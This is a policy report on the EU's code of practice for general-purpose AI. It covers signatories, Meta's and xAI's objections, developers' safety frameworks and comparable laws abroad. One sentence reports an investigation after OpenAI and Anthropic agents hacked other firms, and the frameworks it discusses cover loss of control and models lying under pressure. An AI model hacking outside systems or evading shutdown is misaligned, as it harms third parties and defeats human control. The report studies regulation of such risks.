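As of September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the code, plus Elon Musk's xAI, which had signed only the safety and security chapter. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but not Meta or any major Chinese developer.

### How the list has changed

The European Commission published the first list of signatories in August 2025, with xAI and 26 others on it. Since then, eight companies have left and three have joined.

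| Change | Companies |
|---|---|
| Joined by April 2026 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA |
| Joined between April and August 2026 | AI Studio Delta |
| Left between April and August 2026 | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, Re-AuditIA, Virtuo Turing |

On the European Commission's April list, Re-AuditIA was replaced by "re-inventa", which may be the same company under a new name. By 1 August, "re-inventa" was no longer listed either.

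Neither the Commission nor the companies seem to have explained the departures. No large developer has left. The eight companies that did are little known, and they left in the last months before the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. They may have withdrawn, or the Commission may have removed companies that don't provide a general-purpose model. The European Commission (2025) let "potential future" providers sign, so a company could join the list without having a model. Such a company has no duties under this part of the Act and gains little from signing except publicity.

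### Which signatories have a model with systemic risk

Ten of the code's twelve commitments concern models with systemic risk, so companies without such models take on only two by signing. Because the signatory list doesn't show which companies these are, the grouping below is an estimate based on the size and purpose of the models each company is known for.

| Model with systemic risk? | Signatories |
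|---|---|
| Likely | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, and xAI for the safety chapter |
| Uncertain | Cohere, Domyn, IBM, WRITER |
| Unlikely | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow |

About half of the signatories therefore probably accepted only the commitments on documentation and copyright. The German company Aleph Alpha did so explicitly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that it would endorse those two chapters but not the one on safety, because it had moved from developing frontier models to adapting other companies' models for business customers. The Commission lists the company as a signatory without that qualification, presumably because the safety chapter isn't relevant to it.

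The companies in the first row matter most for the code's influence. They are few, but the drafters wrote the safety chapter for only a few providers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models have signed.

### Meta's two objections

Meta announced its refusal on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", as Kroet reported in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*. He did not identify any of these measures in his statement. Like the European companies that had asked for a pause, Kaplan feared that the rules would hold back frontier AI in Europe and the businesses that build on it.

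Legal uncertainty is an odd reason to prefer the Act on its own. The code often uses words like "appropriate", but the Act's safety standards are even vaguer, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #59* describes them as ambiguous. A company that rejects the code has to work out for itself what "adequate" cybersecurity means and then persuade the AI Office.

A better version of the objection is that a signatory makes specific written promises, each of which the Commission can check, without knowing how the Commission will interpret a promise to take "appropriate" measures. Meta had an additional reason to worry about this because it had released the weights of many of its models, and a developer has little control over a model once other people have downloaded it. Kaplan didn't make this argument, so it is only a guess at what Meta's lawyers had in mind.

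### Does the code go beyond the Act?

Kaplan's second objection is easier to test, because anyone can compare the code with the Act.

| Measure in the code | Closest wording in the Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Model evaluations, including adversarial testing | Article 55 requires both | Same duty |
| First incident report within 2 to 15 days | Report "without undue delay" | More precise |
| Protection of the weights against insiders and well-funded outsiders | "Adequate" cybersecurity | More precise |
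| Safety framework with risk tiers | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | One way to meet a broad duty |
| Independent outside evaluators before release | The preamble mentions external testing as an option | Goes further |
| Free access for independent evaluators after release | None | Goes further |
| Public summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary | None | Goes further |
| Assigned roles and a healthy risk culture | None | Goes further |

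Kaplan was therefore partly right, as the code adds a lot to the Act's few lines. METR (2025), a research group that evaluates advanced models, outlined a safety framework that follows the code. The outline has separate headings for resources, risk culture and public documentation, none of which Article 55 mentions.

"Far beyond the scope" is still an exaggeration. Article 56 of the Act says that a code should cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, so lawmakers expected it to contain more than Article 55 does. A company can hardly manage a risk without making somebody responsible for it. Kaplan's objection is strongest against the rules on letting outsiders examine models, since a developer could test its own model by state-of-the-art methods, but the code allows exceptions to those rules.

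The Commission and the AI Board both found the code adequate, meaning that it covers everything the Act requires. That doesn't answer the objection, because a code that required much more than the Act does could also be found adequate.

### What Meta has done since

Meta still hadn't signed when enforcement began in August 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, called it the notable exception among leading Western developers. A month later, Meta was still missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

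In July 2026, Meta did sign another EU code with a similar name. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content covers the marking and labelling of images, text and other output, which is a separate duty under Article 50 of the Act. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* points out that a company can accept this code and reject the one for general-purpose models without contradicting itself. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories of the labelling code by 18 November, including many small firms and a few public bodies, but not xAI.

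Meta seems willing to sign an EU code that requires little that is new to the company, which may explain why it treated the two codes differently. Reinisch (2026), who heads Meta's public policy in Europe, wrote in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* that the labelling code fits principles Meta had been putting into practice since February 2024. Reinisch also warned against a growing number of different labels and more regulatory complexity.

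Yet Meta does much of what the code requires. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which overlap with three of the four risks that signatories must assess. It does not cover the fourth, harmful manipulation. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) describes how the company applied the framework to a new model. Before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 reached Meta's "high risk" threshold in at least one area, though not for loss of control. Meta added several layers of protection, judged the remaining risk to be "moderate or lower" and released the model.

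Tarn's developer would follow almost the same steps under the code, but it would also have to meet the code's deadlines, let outsiders test the model and send the AI Office a report with few redactions. Meta, by contrast, decides for itself what to include in a report like the one on Muse Spark. Meta therefore more likely objected to making commitments to a regulator than to testing itself.

When Meta released a later version, Muse Spark 1.3, it hadn't decided whether to publish the weights. Publishing them wouldn't free Meta from the Act's safety duties, because the open-source exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk (The Next Web, *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

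### Why xAI signed only one chapter

The Commission confirmed in July 2025 that companies could sign individual chapters instead of the whole code, according to MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out*. xAI accepted the chapter with ten commitments, including outside evaluations and incident reports, and rejected the two chapters with one commitment each. TechInformed reported that xAI criticized the rest of the code as "overreach".

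Copyright was probably the main problem. The transparency chapter mostly requires developers to fill in a fairly short form, which the authorities see only on request. Under the copyright chapter, developers make promises about how they collect data and what their models may reproduce. Rights holders are suing AI companies over both, and a developer might fear that a rights holder would use a broken promise against it in court. The safety chapter carries less legal risk of this kind, and developers decide under it how much risk from their models is acceptable.

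Google had a similar complaint but signed the whole code. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that "departures from EU copyright law", slower approvals and requirements that expose trade secrets could harm European AI.

xAI still has all the duties in Article 53, including the public summary of training data, and it has published one for its Grok model. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found that the part on removing illegal content didn't mention child sexual abuse material. The omission is worrying, but rejecting the transparency chapter doesn't explain it, since the duty to publish the summary comes from the Act and the lab also found serious gaps in signatories' summaries.

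### The Chinese developers and other absentees

No Chinese developer of large models has signed any chapter of the code. Those that haven't signed include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Xiaomi and MiniMax. Some are close to the frontier. The AI Accountability Lab, for example, cites reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 is comparable to the larger American models.

MiniMax is the only one of these companies for which the lab could find a summary of training data. Its example shows that a developer can meet at least one of the Act's duties without signing the code. The other companies' apparent failure to publish a summary matters more than their missing signatures, because the Act requires one from any provider with a newly released model on the EU market. A separate problem is how far the EU can enforce the Act against a Chinese company whose model Europeans download.

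There are American absentees besides Meta, too. Apple and Nvidia both develop models and neither is on the list.

### What changes in law when a company refuses

A company that refuses to sign the code still has all of the Act's duties, but refusing changes how it proves compliance and how the Commission is likely to treat it.

| | Signatory of the whole code | Company that signs nothing |
|---|---|---|
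| Duties under Articles 53 and 55 | Apply | Apply |
| Proof of compliance | Following the code | Other adequate means, which it must report to the AI Office |
| Focus of supervision | Whether it keeps to the code | Whether its own measures are sufficient |
| Requests for information or model access | Fewer expected | More expected, throughout the model's life |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The same |
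| Setting the fine | The Commission considers commitments under the code | No such commitments to consider |
| Signatory Taskforce | Can take part | No place as a signatory |

Suppose Tarn's developer had refused to sign, and its own rules allowed ten days to report a cybersecurity breach instead of the code's five. The developer wouldn't break the law simply by taking ten days, but it would have to explain why this was still "without undue delay". It would need a similar explanation wherever else it fell short of the code. The European Commission also expects to ask non-signatories about changes they make to a model after release, because it knows less about how they comply.

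Although the code is voluntary, it may in practice constrain companies that don't sign it. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, saw some of the AI Office's first formal requests for information. He writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If the AI Office holds to that, a company that refuses to sign will still have to match the code's substance. This would strengthen Kaplan's second objection, because companies would be judged against measures that go beyond the Act and that they never agreed to.

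Signatories gain a clearer target, more trust from the regulator and a say, through the taskforce, in how the code works in practice, but they can still be questioned and investigated. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia received requests in August 2026. Since the code had 22 full or partial signatories, at least nine of those companies had not signed. But some of the most sensitive questions went to companies that had signed the whole code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reportedly had to document their internal security practices, according to Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026). In October, Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their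 agents had hacked other firms. Signing may reduce routine questions, but it does little to protect a company whose model has just caused a serious incident.

### Why the others signed

Western developers of advanced models have broadly accepted the code. They may agree with it, think it requires little of them, or fear what happens if they refuse.

Few of the large companies were enthusiastic. Google signed despite its misgivings. Microsoft's head of European government affairs said signing would build trust in its models, but added that the Act "would benefit from simplification". Judging by these statements, both companies would have preferred lighter rules but decided that signing was better than refusing.

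The Commission gave companies a reason to sign. After Meta's refusal, a spokesperson called the code a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark" and warned that companies choosing another route risked more scrutiny, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. That risk was probably enough to persuade a company for which signing was already little burden, but Meta was willing to accept the extra scrutiny, and xAI accepted it for two chapters.

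Signing was fairly easy for the leading developers because they already had safety frameworks and tested their models, could set their own risk limits, and could withdraw at any time. The summary of training data is a better test of their commitment, because it required them to publish information they had kept secret. They did badly at first. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised three signatories for releasing new models without a proper summary, even though they had acknowledged this duty by signing. Tech Policy Press's *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* later found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI.

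By 7 August 2026, five days after the Commission's enforcement powers began, the AI Accountability Lab had found 39 summaries, including some from all three of those companies. It thought about 20 were still missing. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT 5.6 Luna but not for GPT 5.6 Sol, although it might not need one for Sol if that model is built on Luna. The lab graded most summaries about C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Providers named common datasets without saying which version they had used, and none listed the websites they had crawled.

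OpenAI and Google had signed the transparency and copyright chapters, and xAI had rejected them. Yet all three were late, and all had published something by the time fines were possible. For this duty, the prospect of enforcement seems to have mattered more than a signature. Three companies are a small sample, and some may have needed the time to prepare. Still, the comparison suggests that the list of signatories is a poor measure of the EU's influence on what developers do.

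Most of the developers therefore probably signed because complying cost them little and a binding law backed the code. If so, large developers might leave once complying became expensive. None had left by September 2026, but they had not yet had to accept a stricter text than the one they signed in 2025. That could change, because the AI Office has promised to review the code at least every two years.

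## Whether developers apply the European rules worldwide

Several leading developers have written parts of the code into safety documents that cover their operations worldwide. There is much less evidence that the code changed a model or the safeguards around one. The best candidate for such a change is a higher security standard for Google's model weights, but Google hasn't attributed it to the code.

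Because the code borrowed much from the developers, a safety framework that matches it doesn't prove a de facto effect. What the developers were already doing in July 2025 therefore matters.

### What developers did before the code

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by Lily Stelling and seven colleagues, came out a day after the code. They took the 16 safety and security commitments in the code's third draft and searched the public documents of over a dozen companies for passages relevant to each measure. The documents were mainly safety frameworks and model cards, the reports that developers publish with new models.

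Stelling and colleagues' main finding was that at least five companies had a precedent for most measures, but their test was generous. A company could count as having a precedent even if it did less than the draft asked or did not follow its own written policies. The study did not try to judge compliance. More than half of the companies may have had no precedent for a given measure, and the five that had one may differ from measure to measure.

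CSET reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that the final chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". Both conclusions can be right, because each measure may already be in use at some companies, while a company that must adopt all of them would still have to change.

The safety frameworks are older than the code. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 16 companies agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish one, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, so at least eight of the twenty had not kept their promise. The twelve include no Chinese developer, but they do include Meta and Nvidia, which haven't signed the code.

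Developers that signed the code presented it as confirmation of what they already did. OpenAI wrote in *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* that signing "reinforces" measures it had pioneered. Anthropic said it had long championed the code's principles. Both companies had an obvious interest in saying so, but Stelling's comparison largely supports them.

At first, signing also changed little that the public could see. In November 2025, a table in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compared the code with the companies' frameworks. The versions it listed for OpenAI and Anthropic were from April and May 2025, before the code was final.

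### What the frameworks contain now

By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all published new documents. OpenAI and xAI name the code in theirs.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the company's safety framework under California's law on frontier AI and the public summary of its framework under the European code. Its definitions draw on both the law and the code. For example, loss of control includes the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, as in the code, and autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, as in the Californian law.

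A few passages of the OpenAI document apply only to Europe. OpenAI Ireland provides the company's most advanced models in the EU, and its board oversees their risks "for EU purposes". OpenAI also promises to update a model report when its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold, but only for models that are subject to the AI Act. The promise covers any advanced model that OpenAI sells in Europe, wherever the customer is, so it includes the copy that Brazilians use. But the code only requires OpenAI to send the update to the AI Office, so Brazilians would benefit only if OpenAI changed the model as a result.

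OpenAI has also kept its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework, which it says is still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). Similarly, Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary when it published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 for California's law "and other regulatory requirements".

Google has a single document, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A member of GovAI's team welcomed this in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, arguing that the other two companies didn't need separate compliance documents. Google's list of texts that informed the framework includes Anthropic's page on the Californian law, but neither the list nor the framework's change log mentions the European code.

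xAI's framework changed the most. The version that xAI (2025) issued in August 2025 covered two kinds of risk, malicious use and loss of control. In December, xAI (2025) rewrote it to comply with California's law and kept the same two. The version of June 2026 has four risk domains, the same four that the code specifies, and xAI (2026) cites the code's safety chapter as the source. Much of the new text also follows the code's procedure, from gathering background information to deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

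None of these documents is for Europe alone. Where a company has two, one covers what the law requires and the other covers what the company has chosen to do. This is some evidence for the Brussels effect, because the developers found it easier to write one compliance document than one for each jurisdiction. But writing a single document takes little effort and doesn't commit a developer to using the same safeguards everywhere.

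### Harmful manipulation as a test case

The manipulation of large populations, one of the code's four risks, helps distinguish European influence from Californian. Every signatory of the code's safety chapter must assess this risk, but California's law leaves it out of its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers weapons, cyberattacks and other serious crimes by an AI, and models that evade control.

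| Developer | Signed the safety chapter? | Harmful manipulation in its framework |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Yes | Absent in December 2025, present in June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Not mentioned in December 2025, listed by July 2026 |
| OpenAI | Yes | In the compliance framework of May 2026 |
| Google | Yes | Already there before the update of April 2026 |
| Meta | No | Absent |

The pattern is what one would expect if the code had an effect. xAI is the clearest case because it revised its framework twice in six months. The first revision, made for California, didn't change the risk categories, while the second added manipulation and mentioned the code. The evidence for Anthropic is a change in how it describes its framework. Its December announcement listed only the other risks, but the company had added manipulation to the list by July 2026. Meta is the only developer in the table that refused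 to sign, and one refusal isn't enough to rule out other explanations.

However, the developers have done less about manipulation than about the other risks. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. It has published no risk tiers for manipulation, although the code requires tiers for all four risks. OpenAI's unpublished framework may contain more. Google has one threshold for manipulation, also exploratory. xAI has separate passages on how it addresses the other three risks but none on manipulation. The code has probably changed which risks these companies list, but these documents show little sign of new protection against manipulation.

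### Whether any safeguard changed

Google's framework of April 2026 contains the most plausible example of a stronger safeguard. Google previously recommended the second of the security levels devised by RAND, an American research organisation, for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. It now recommends "2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. According to the GovAI team member, the additions include staff dedicated to insider risk, background checks and simulated attacks by capable adversaries.

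The code requires signatories to defend against both kinds of attacker and lists background checks. The timing is also consistent with the code having influenced Google, which made the change less than four months before the Commission could impose fines. But companies have other reasons to protect their models from theft, and the GovAI post notes growing concern about insiders at AI companies. A published standard also doesn't show what Google was already doing. If the code caused the change, people outside Europe benefit too.

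xAI widened its security goal in a similar way. In December it aimed to stop a "motivated non-state actor" from stealing its most important model information, and in June it added insiders and state-sponsored attackers. Yet the main protections it names for the weights are the same in both versions: encryption, access controls based on people's roles, and real-time monitoring. The June version adds the security standards behind them.

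In another respect, xAI's framework became less precise. The December version allowed a model's release only if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and was dishonest less than half the time on a test of whether models lie under pressure. The June version's passages on these risks contain neither number. xAI may have given the AI Office figures that it hasn't published, but outsiders now have fewer published limits to hold the company to.

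xAI also describes stronger protection against cyberattacks than it did in December. Then, it relied mainly on training and instructing its models to refuse, because tests had found them less capable than human professionals. In June it also described moderation filters and monitoring of the models in use. By then xAI thought frontier models could give attackers meaningful help, which would be reason enough for the change without any law.

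Signs of change are weaker where the code calls for outside scrutiny. Signatories must normally have independent evaluators test their most advanced models, but OpenAI says in its framework only that it "may" seek input from outside experts. Google's framework provides for outside involvement where "required or appropriate". Both companies do work with outsiders, and the code binds them regardless of what their frameworks say, but neither has made a firm public promise to apply the European rule in all markets.

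OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) on 31 July, two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, to explain how it had strengthened its approach in line with the EU framework. The article covers tests before release, reports on new models, a network of outside testers and the two frameworks. It presents most of this as work that had gone on for years and, despite that purpose, doesn't identify any model safeguard that OpenAI introduced because of the code.

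The article's closest evidence of worldwide application concerns the separate code for labelling AI-generated content. OpenAI was extending its watermarks from images to audio and working on text, and it linked this work to its commitments under that code. The article doesn't limit the work to European users.

### A promise the code did not preserve

Signing the code does not necessarily stop developers from abandoning earlier promises. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy implied that the company would pause the development and release of a model if it couldn't keep the risks acceptable. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, about half a year after signing the code.

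Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company reasoned that a developer pausing alone would fall behind less careful competitors and lose its influence over safety. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors didn't match them. Anthropic kept the protections it already had, but turned some of the stronger ones it had planned into recommendations for the whole industry.

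The code still forbids Anthropic from going ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable by the company's own criteria, but that duty didn't keep its broader voluntary promise in place. Having a separate compliance document may even make the voluntary one easier to loosen, because the company can do so without changing the text it uses to show regulators that it complies.

The same revision introduced public Risk Reports every three to six months. Williams and Freund note that the reports' content is broadly consistent with what developers are expected to report to authorities under California's rules and the European code. If those rules led Anthropic to publish the reports, people everywhere gained information as a result. But Anthropic gave its own reasons for publishing them, and making them public goes further than the code normally requires.

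### Privacy policies and access to products

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) found almost no trace of the AI Act in the privacy policies it studied. The team collected 74 versions of privacy policies for large language models and 115 related documents from 11 providers in five countries. They compared each version with the next, sentence by sentence, and found 3,463 changes. Two researchers sorted these by subject, and the team compared the policy updates with a timeline of 18 product launches and regulatory actions.

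Only the French company Mistral referred to the AI Act, in additional terms on each party's responsibilities. References to the GDPR were much more common. Five providers, including DeepSeek, used its term "data controller", and several replaced "personal information" with the GDPR's "personal data".

This is weak evidence about the code. The documents run only to August 2025, the month in which the duties for general-purpose models began. Privacy policies are also unlikely to cover those duties, which concern safety tests, copyright and reports to the AI Office. And a count of mentions can miss influence, because providers sometimes replace the name of a law with a general phrase, as OpenAI did when it changed references to California's privacy law to "local law".

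The study is more useful as evidence of how developers respond to European law in general. They often write separate terms for Europe, even on privacy, where the GDPR is the standard example of the Brussels effect. For example, OpenAI has a European privacy policy, and in February 2025 xAI moved its section on European privacy rights into an addendum.

Tao and colleagues also found that providers changed their policies after regulators acted against them. OpenAI explained its legal grounds for using personal data a month after Italy banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over the use of personal data to train Grok. The researchers treat these as correlations. If providers respond to the AI Act in the same way, documents from before enforcement began in August 2026 would understate its eventual effect.

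The Italian ban also shows that European law can keep a product out of part of Europe. In that case, a regulator stopped the service under privacy law, more than two years before the duties for general-purpose models began. A developer that withheld a model from Europe to avoid the AI Act would be better evidence against the Brussels effect, since it would be choosing to sell under weaker rules elsewhere. The restricted releases that GovAI listed for early 2026 don't clearly show developers doing this, because American security concerns could also explain some of them.

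Since May 2026, OpenAI has worked with EU and national agencies, companies and operators of critical infrastructure to give them access to its most advanced cybersecurity models. This is evidence against a general retreat from the European market, though it doesn't prove that Europeans get every model on time.

### Separating Europe's influence from other causes

Developers' earlier promises, American state laws and the European code call for similar measures, partly because they have common origins. Williams and Freund write that the companies' own frameworks were a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the state proposals that became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice. A developer that tests for biological risks might therefore be keeping its own promise and complying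 with two laws at the same time.

California's law is at least as plausible a cause of some of the changes as the EU's rules. Anthropic announced its compliance framework less than a month before the Californian law took effect. It named the law in the announcement and credited it with ensuring that developers can't quietly abandon their commitments later.

Developers also copy each other. Tao and colleagues found a passage in xAI's privacy policy that closely resembled an earlier one in Anthropic's. xAI's framework of June 2026 also seems to contain copied text. Its sentence on reviewing risk tiers is identical to one OpenAI had published a month earlier. Its definition of harmful manipulation matches Google's word for word, although xAI cites the code for the terminology. The code probably gave xAI a reason to cover manipulation, but the company seems to have taken the wording from a competitor.

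Testing the models would reveal more than reading their documents. Suppose testers send Tarn, the invented Californian model from earlier sections, 1,000 borderline requests for help with cyberattacks from accounts in Lyon, then send the same requests from accounts in Denver. If Tarn refuses 300 in Lyon and 100 in Denver, its developer probably uses a stricter filter for Europe, and there is no de facto effect for that safeguard. If it refuses 300 in both places, the developer applies one standard, but testers can't tell why from the result.

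To learn whether the code caused a model's refusals, testers would need results from before its developer signed the code and from a similar company that never signed. If refusals rose at the developer that signed but not at the other company, and neither the models' abilities nor American law could explain the difference, the code would be the most likely cause. Measures that only the code requires are the best to track, so tests on manipulation are more informative than tests on biological weapons.

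A change in US law could provide another test. CSIS reports that the US government wants a federal framework that would override state laws. If Congress passed one with weaker requirements than California's, developers would lose one legal reason for their current practices. Any practice they then dropped in America but kept in Europe would have depended on state law in America. Practices they kept everywhere could be due to the EU or to the companies' own convictions, and what developers did if the EU relaxed its rules too would show which.

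## Whether other governments have adopted similar rules

Many governments now address the same subjects as the EU's rules for general-purpose models, but few do so in binding law. There is no good evidence that any of them based a law on the code of practice. South Korea has come closest to the EU's approach, though its fines are far smaller. California and New York have binding laws for the largest developers, but these draw more on the companies' own promises than on the EU's rules. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted more ambitious bills, none of which had passed by the end of July 2026.

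### A survey of twenty jurisdictions

The most detailed evidence on whether other governments have adopted similar rules comes from Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. They define a middle power as a jurisdiction that has some influence over how people use AI but hosts no frontier developer. They study the EU, France, Germany, Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Peru, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India, Singapore, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. The sample excludes the United States and China, the two governments with the most power over leading developers, so it can't show whether either has followed the EU.

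The researchers looked for individual provisions, usually one section of a law, guideline, strategy or bill, in four areas:

- assessing systemic risks;
- evaluating models or verifying claims about them;
- prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

The team included a document only if it defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or dealt with risks specific to it. They excluded broader AI laws that did neither, as well as rules on defence. By 30 July 2026 they had found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Anthropic's Claude models helped extract most of the provisions, and a researcher checked each one against the original text.

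The team also recorded where it found no rules. For each jurisdiction, a researcher searched statute databases, official gazettes and the websites of ministries and regulators for the same list of terms, and an outside expert reviewed the result. If the researcher completed the search and found nothing in one of the four areas, the team coded a "confirmed absence", and if the search was incomplete, it coded the area as uncertain. This separates a country that has no duty to report incidents from one that nobody has checked, which an ordinary list of laws can't do. The method isn't foolproof. The team lacked fluent readers of Korean, Arabic, Hebrew and German and relied partly on machine translation, even though Korea is one of the most important cases.

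Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three of the areas, but only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, Britain 12 and South Korea eight. Ten jurisdictions, including Japan, Israel and Switzerland, have no binding provisions of their own.

Even these numbers make other countries' rules look more like the EU's than they are, because most of the binding provisions don't apply to the companies that build models. All 12 British provisions are in two laws, one on online safety and one on crime, and none imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Brazil's provisions bind courts, election campaigns and people who commit certain crimes. Outside the EU, no provider has a binding duty to report serious incidents, and only Korea requires developers to assess risks across the whole economy.

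Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Korea may be an exception, because their paper's chapter on evaluation counts Article 30 of Korea's AI law as binding on developers. CEPA describes third-party certification in Korea as optional, which may explain the paper's inconsistency. Either way, at most two of the twenty jurisdictions have such a requirement.

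Governments have been quicker to test models themselves than to require developers to test them. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a safety institute or similar body, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on what it finds.

In the survey, governments outside Korea that borrowed from the AI Act mostly adopted its category of high-risk uses, and none adopted its separate classification for general-purpose models. The code of practice explains only the duties for those models, so a country could copy much of the Act and still have no use for the code.

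The 22% figure has two limitations. The researchers built their four areas partly from the AI Act, so the EU was bound to score well. They also coded the text of documents, and some guidance has more force than its legal form suggests. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a bank in the Emirates that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence. But this pressure reaches companies that a government already supervises or buys from, so a Californian developer would feel it mainly when selling to the Japanese state or to an Emirati bank.

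### Few imitators

A CEPA article reached a similar conclusion about the AI Act as a whole. It found that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, while Britain, Australia, New Zealand, Switzerland, Singapore and Japan preferred lighter rules. This is weaker evidence than the survey because the article, which relies on its author's own study, doesn't explain how the countries were chosen or how close a law had to be to count as similar.

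CEPA's other examples of imitation offer little evidence that governments have copied the code. Peru has two AI laws that echo the EU's, but Schwab and colleagues found nothing there on general-purpose AI except prohibitions in a criminal statute. Norway is incorporating the AI Act into its own law, but this isn't an example of the Brussels effect, because Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and adopts much of the EU's single-market law anyway.

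The article suggests several reasons for the lack of interest. The Act combines product safety, fundamental rights and voluntary codes in one text that even EU lawyers find hard to follow. It also came before international bodies had settled on an approach, and it puts much of the cost on companies before they release anything. CEPA thinks a serious accident could still lead politicians to turn to the European text because it already exists.

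#### South Korea: adopted, with little force

South Korea passed its AI law in December 2024 and a decree with the details in January 2026. It is the only jurisdiction in the survey besides the EU that has put binding duties on providers of general-purpose models. Like the EU, it uses training computation to decide which models are covered, but its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. In Korea, a model must also be state of the art and meet a severity test, so fewer models qualify.

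Korea's penalties are also much weaker, with fines capped at 30 million won (about €21,000). The law does not mention any of the catastrophic risks in the European code, such as biological weapons or loss of control. It also created no channel for reporting serious incidents, although in the summer of 2026 the government was consulting on a notice for the most powerful models that might add one.

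The code was still in early drafts when Korea passed its law, so the law can't be a copy of it. The AI Act was already in force, and CEPA finds the Act's language of risk and transparency in the Korean text. If Korea borrowed from the EU, it took the idea of regulating models by their capability but left out most of the provisions that would make a large developer change its behaviour.

#### Brazil: diluted, then delayed

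Brazil's general AI bill dates from 2023 and sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does. The Senate approved it in late 2024, after industry pressure had weakened some of the high-risk rules. It then went to the lower house, where it was still in committee in July 2026. The bill would require providers to assess risks, evaluate their systems and report serious incidents by a deadline that authorities have yet to set.

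In the meantime, Brazilian institutions have made rules for their own areas. The council that governs the courts requires them to report harmful incidents with generative AI within 72 hours and to have impact assessments audited. The reporting rule is one of only three provisions in the survey with both a deadline and a consequence for missing it, and the other two are European. The council's requirements hold courts accountable for the AI they use but don't apply to the companies that built it.

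#### Canada: stalled

Canadian lawmakers began work in 2022 on an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that resembled the EU's approach, and CEPA described it as still in progress. By July 2026 it had evidently lapsed, since Schwab and colleagues list only Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria as having AI bills of this kind in parliament. A Canadian expert told them not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority was to commercialise the technology. Canada has a voluntary code, but the expert gave it little weight because the major frontier developers hadn't signed it. Most of those developers did sign the EU's code, but that code is backed by a binding law.

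#### Chile, Kenya and Nigeria: bills without laws

Chile is the clearest case of borrowing from the AI Act. An expert there described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the Act. Academics, companies and civil society groups opposed the bill at public hearings, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it.

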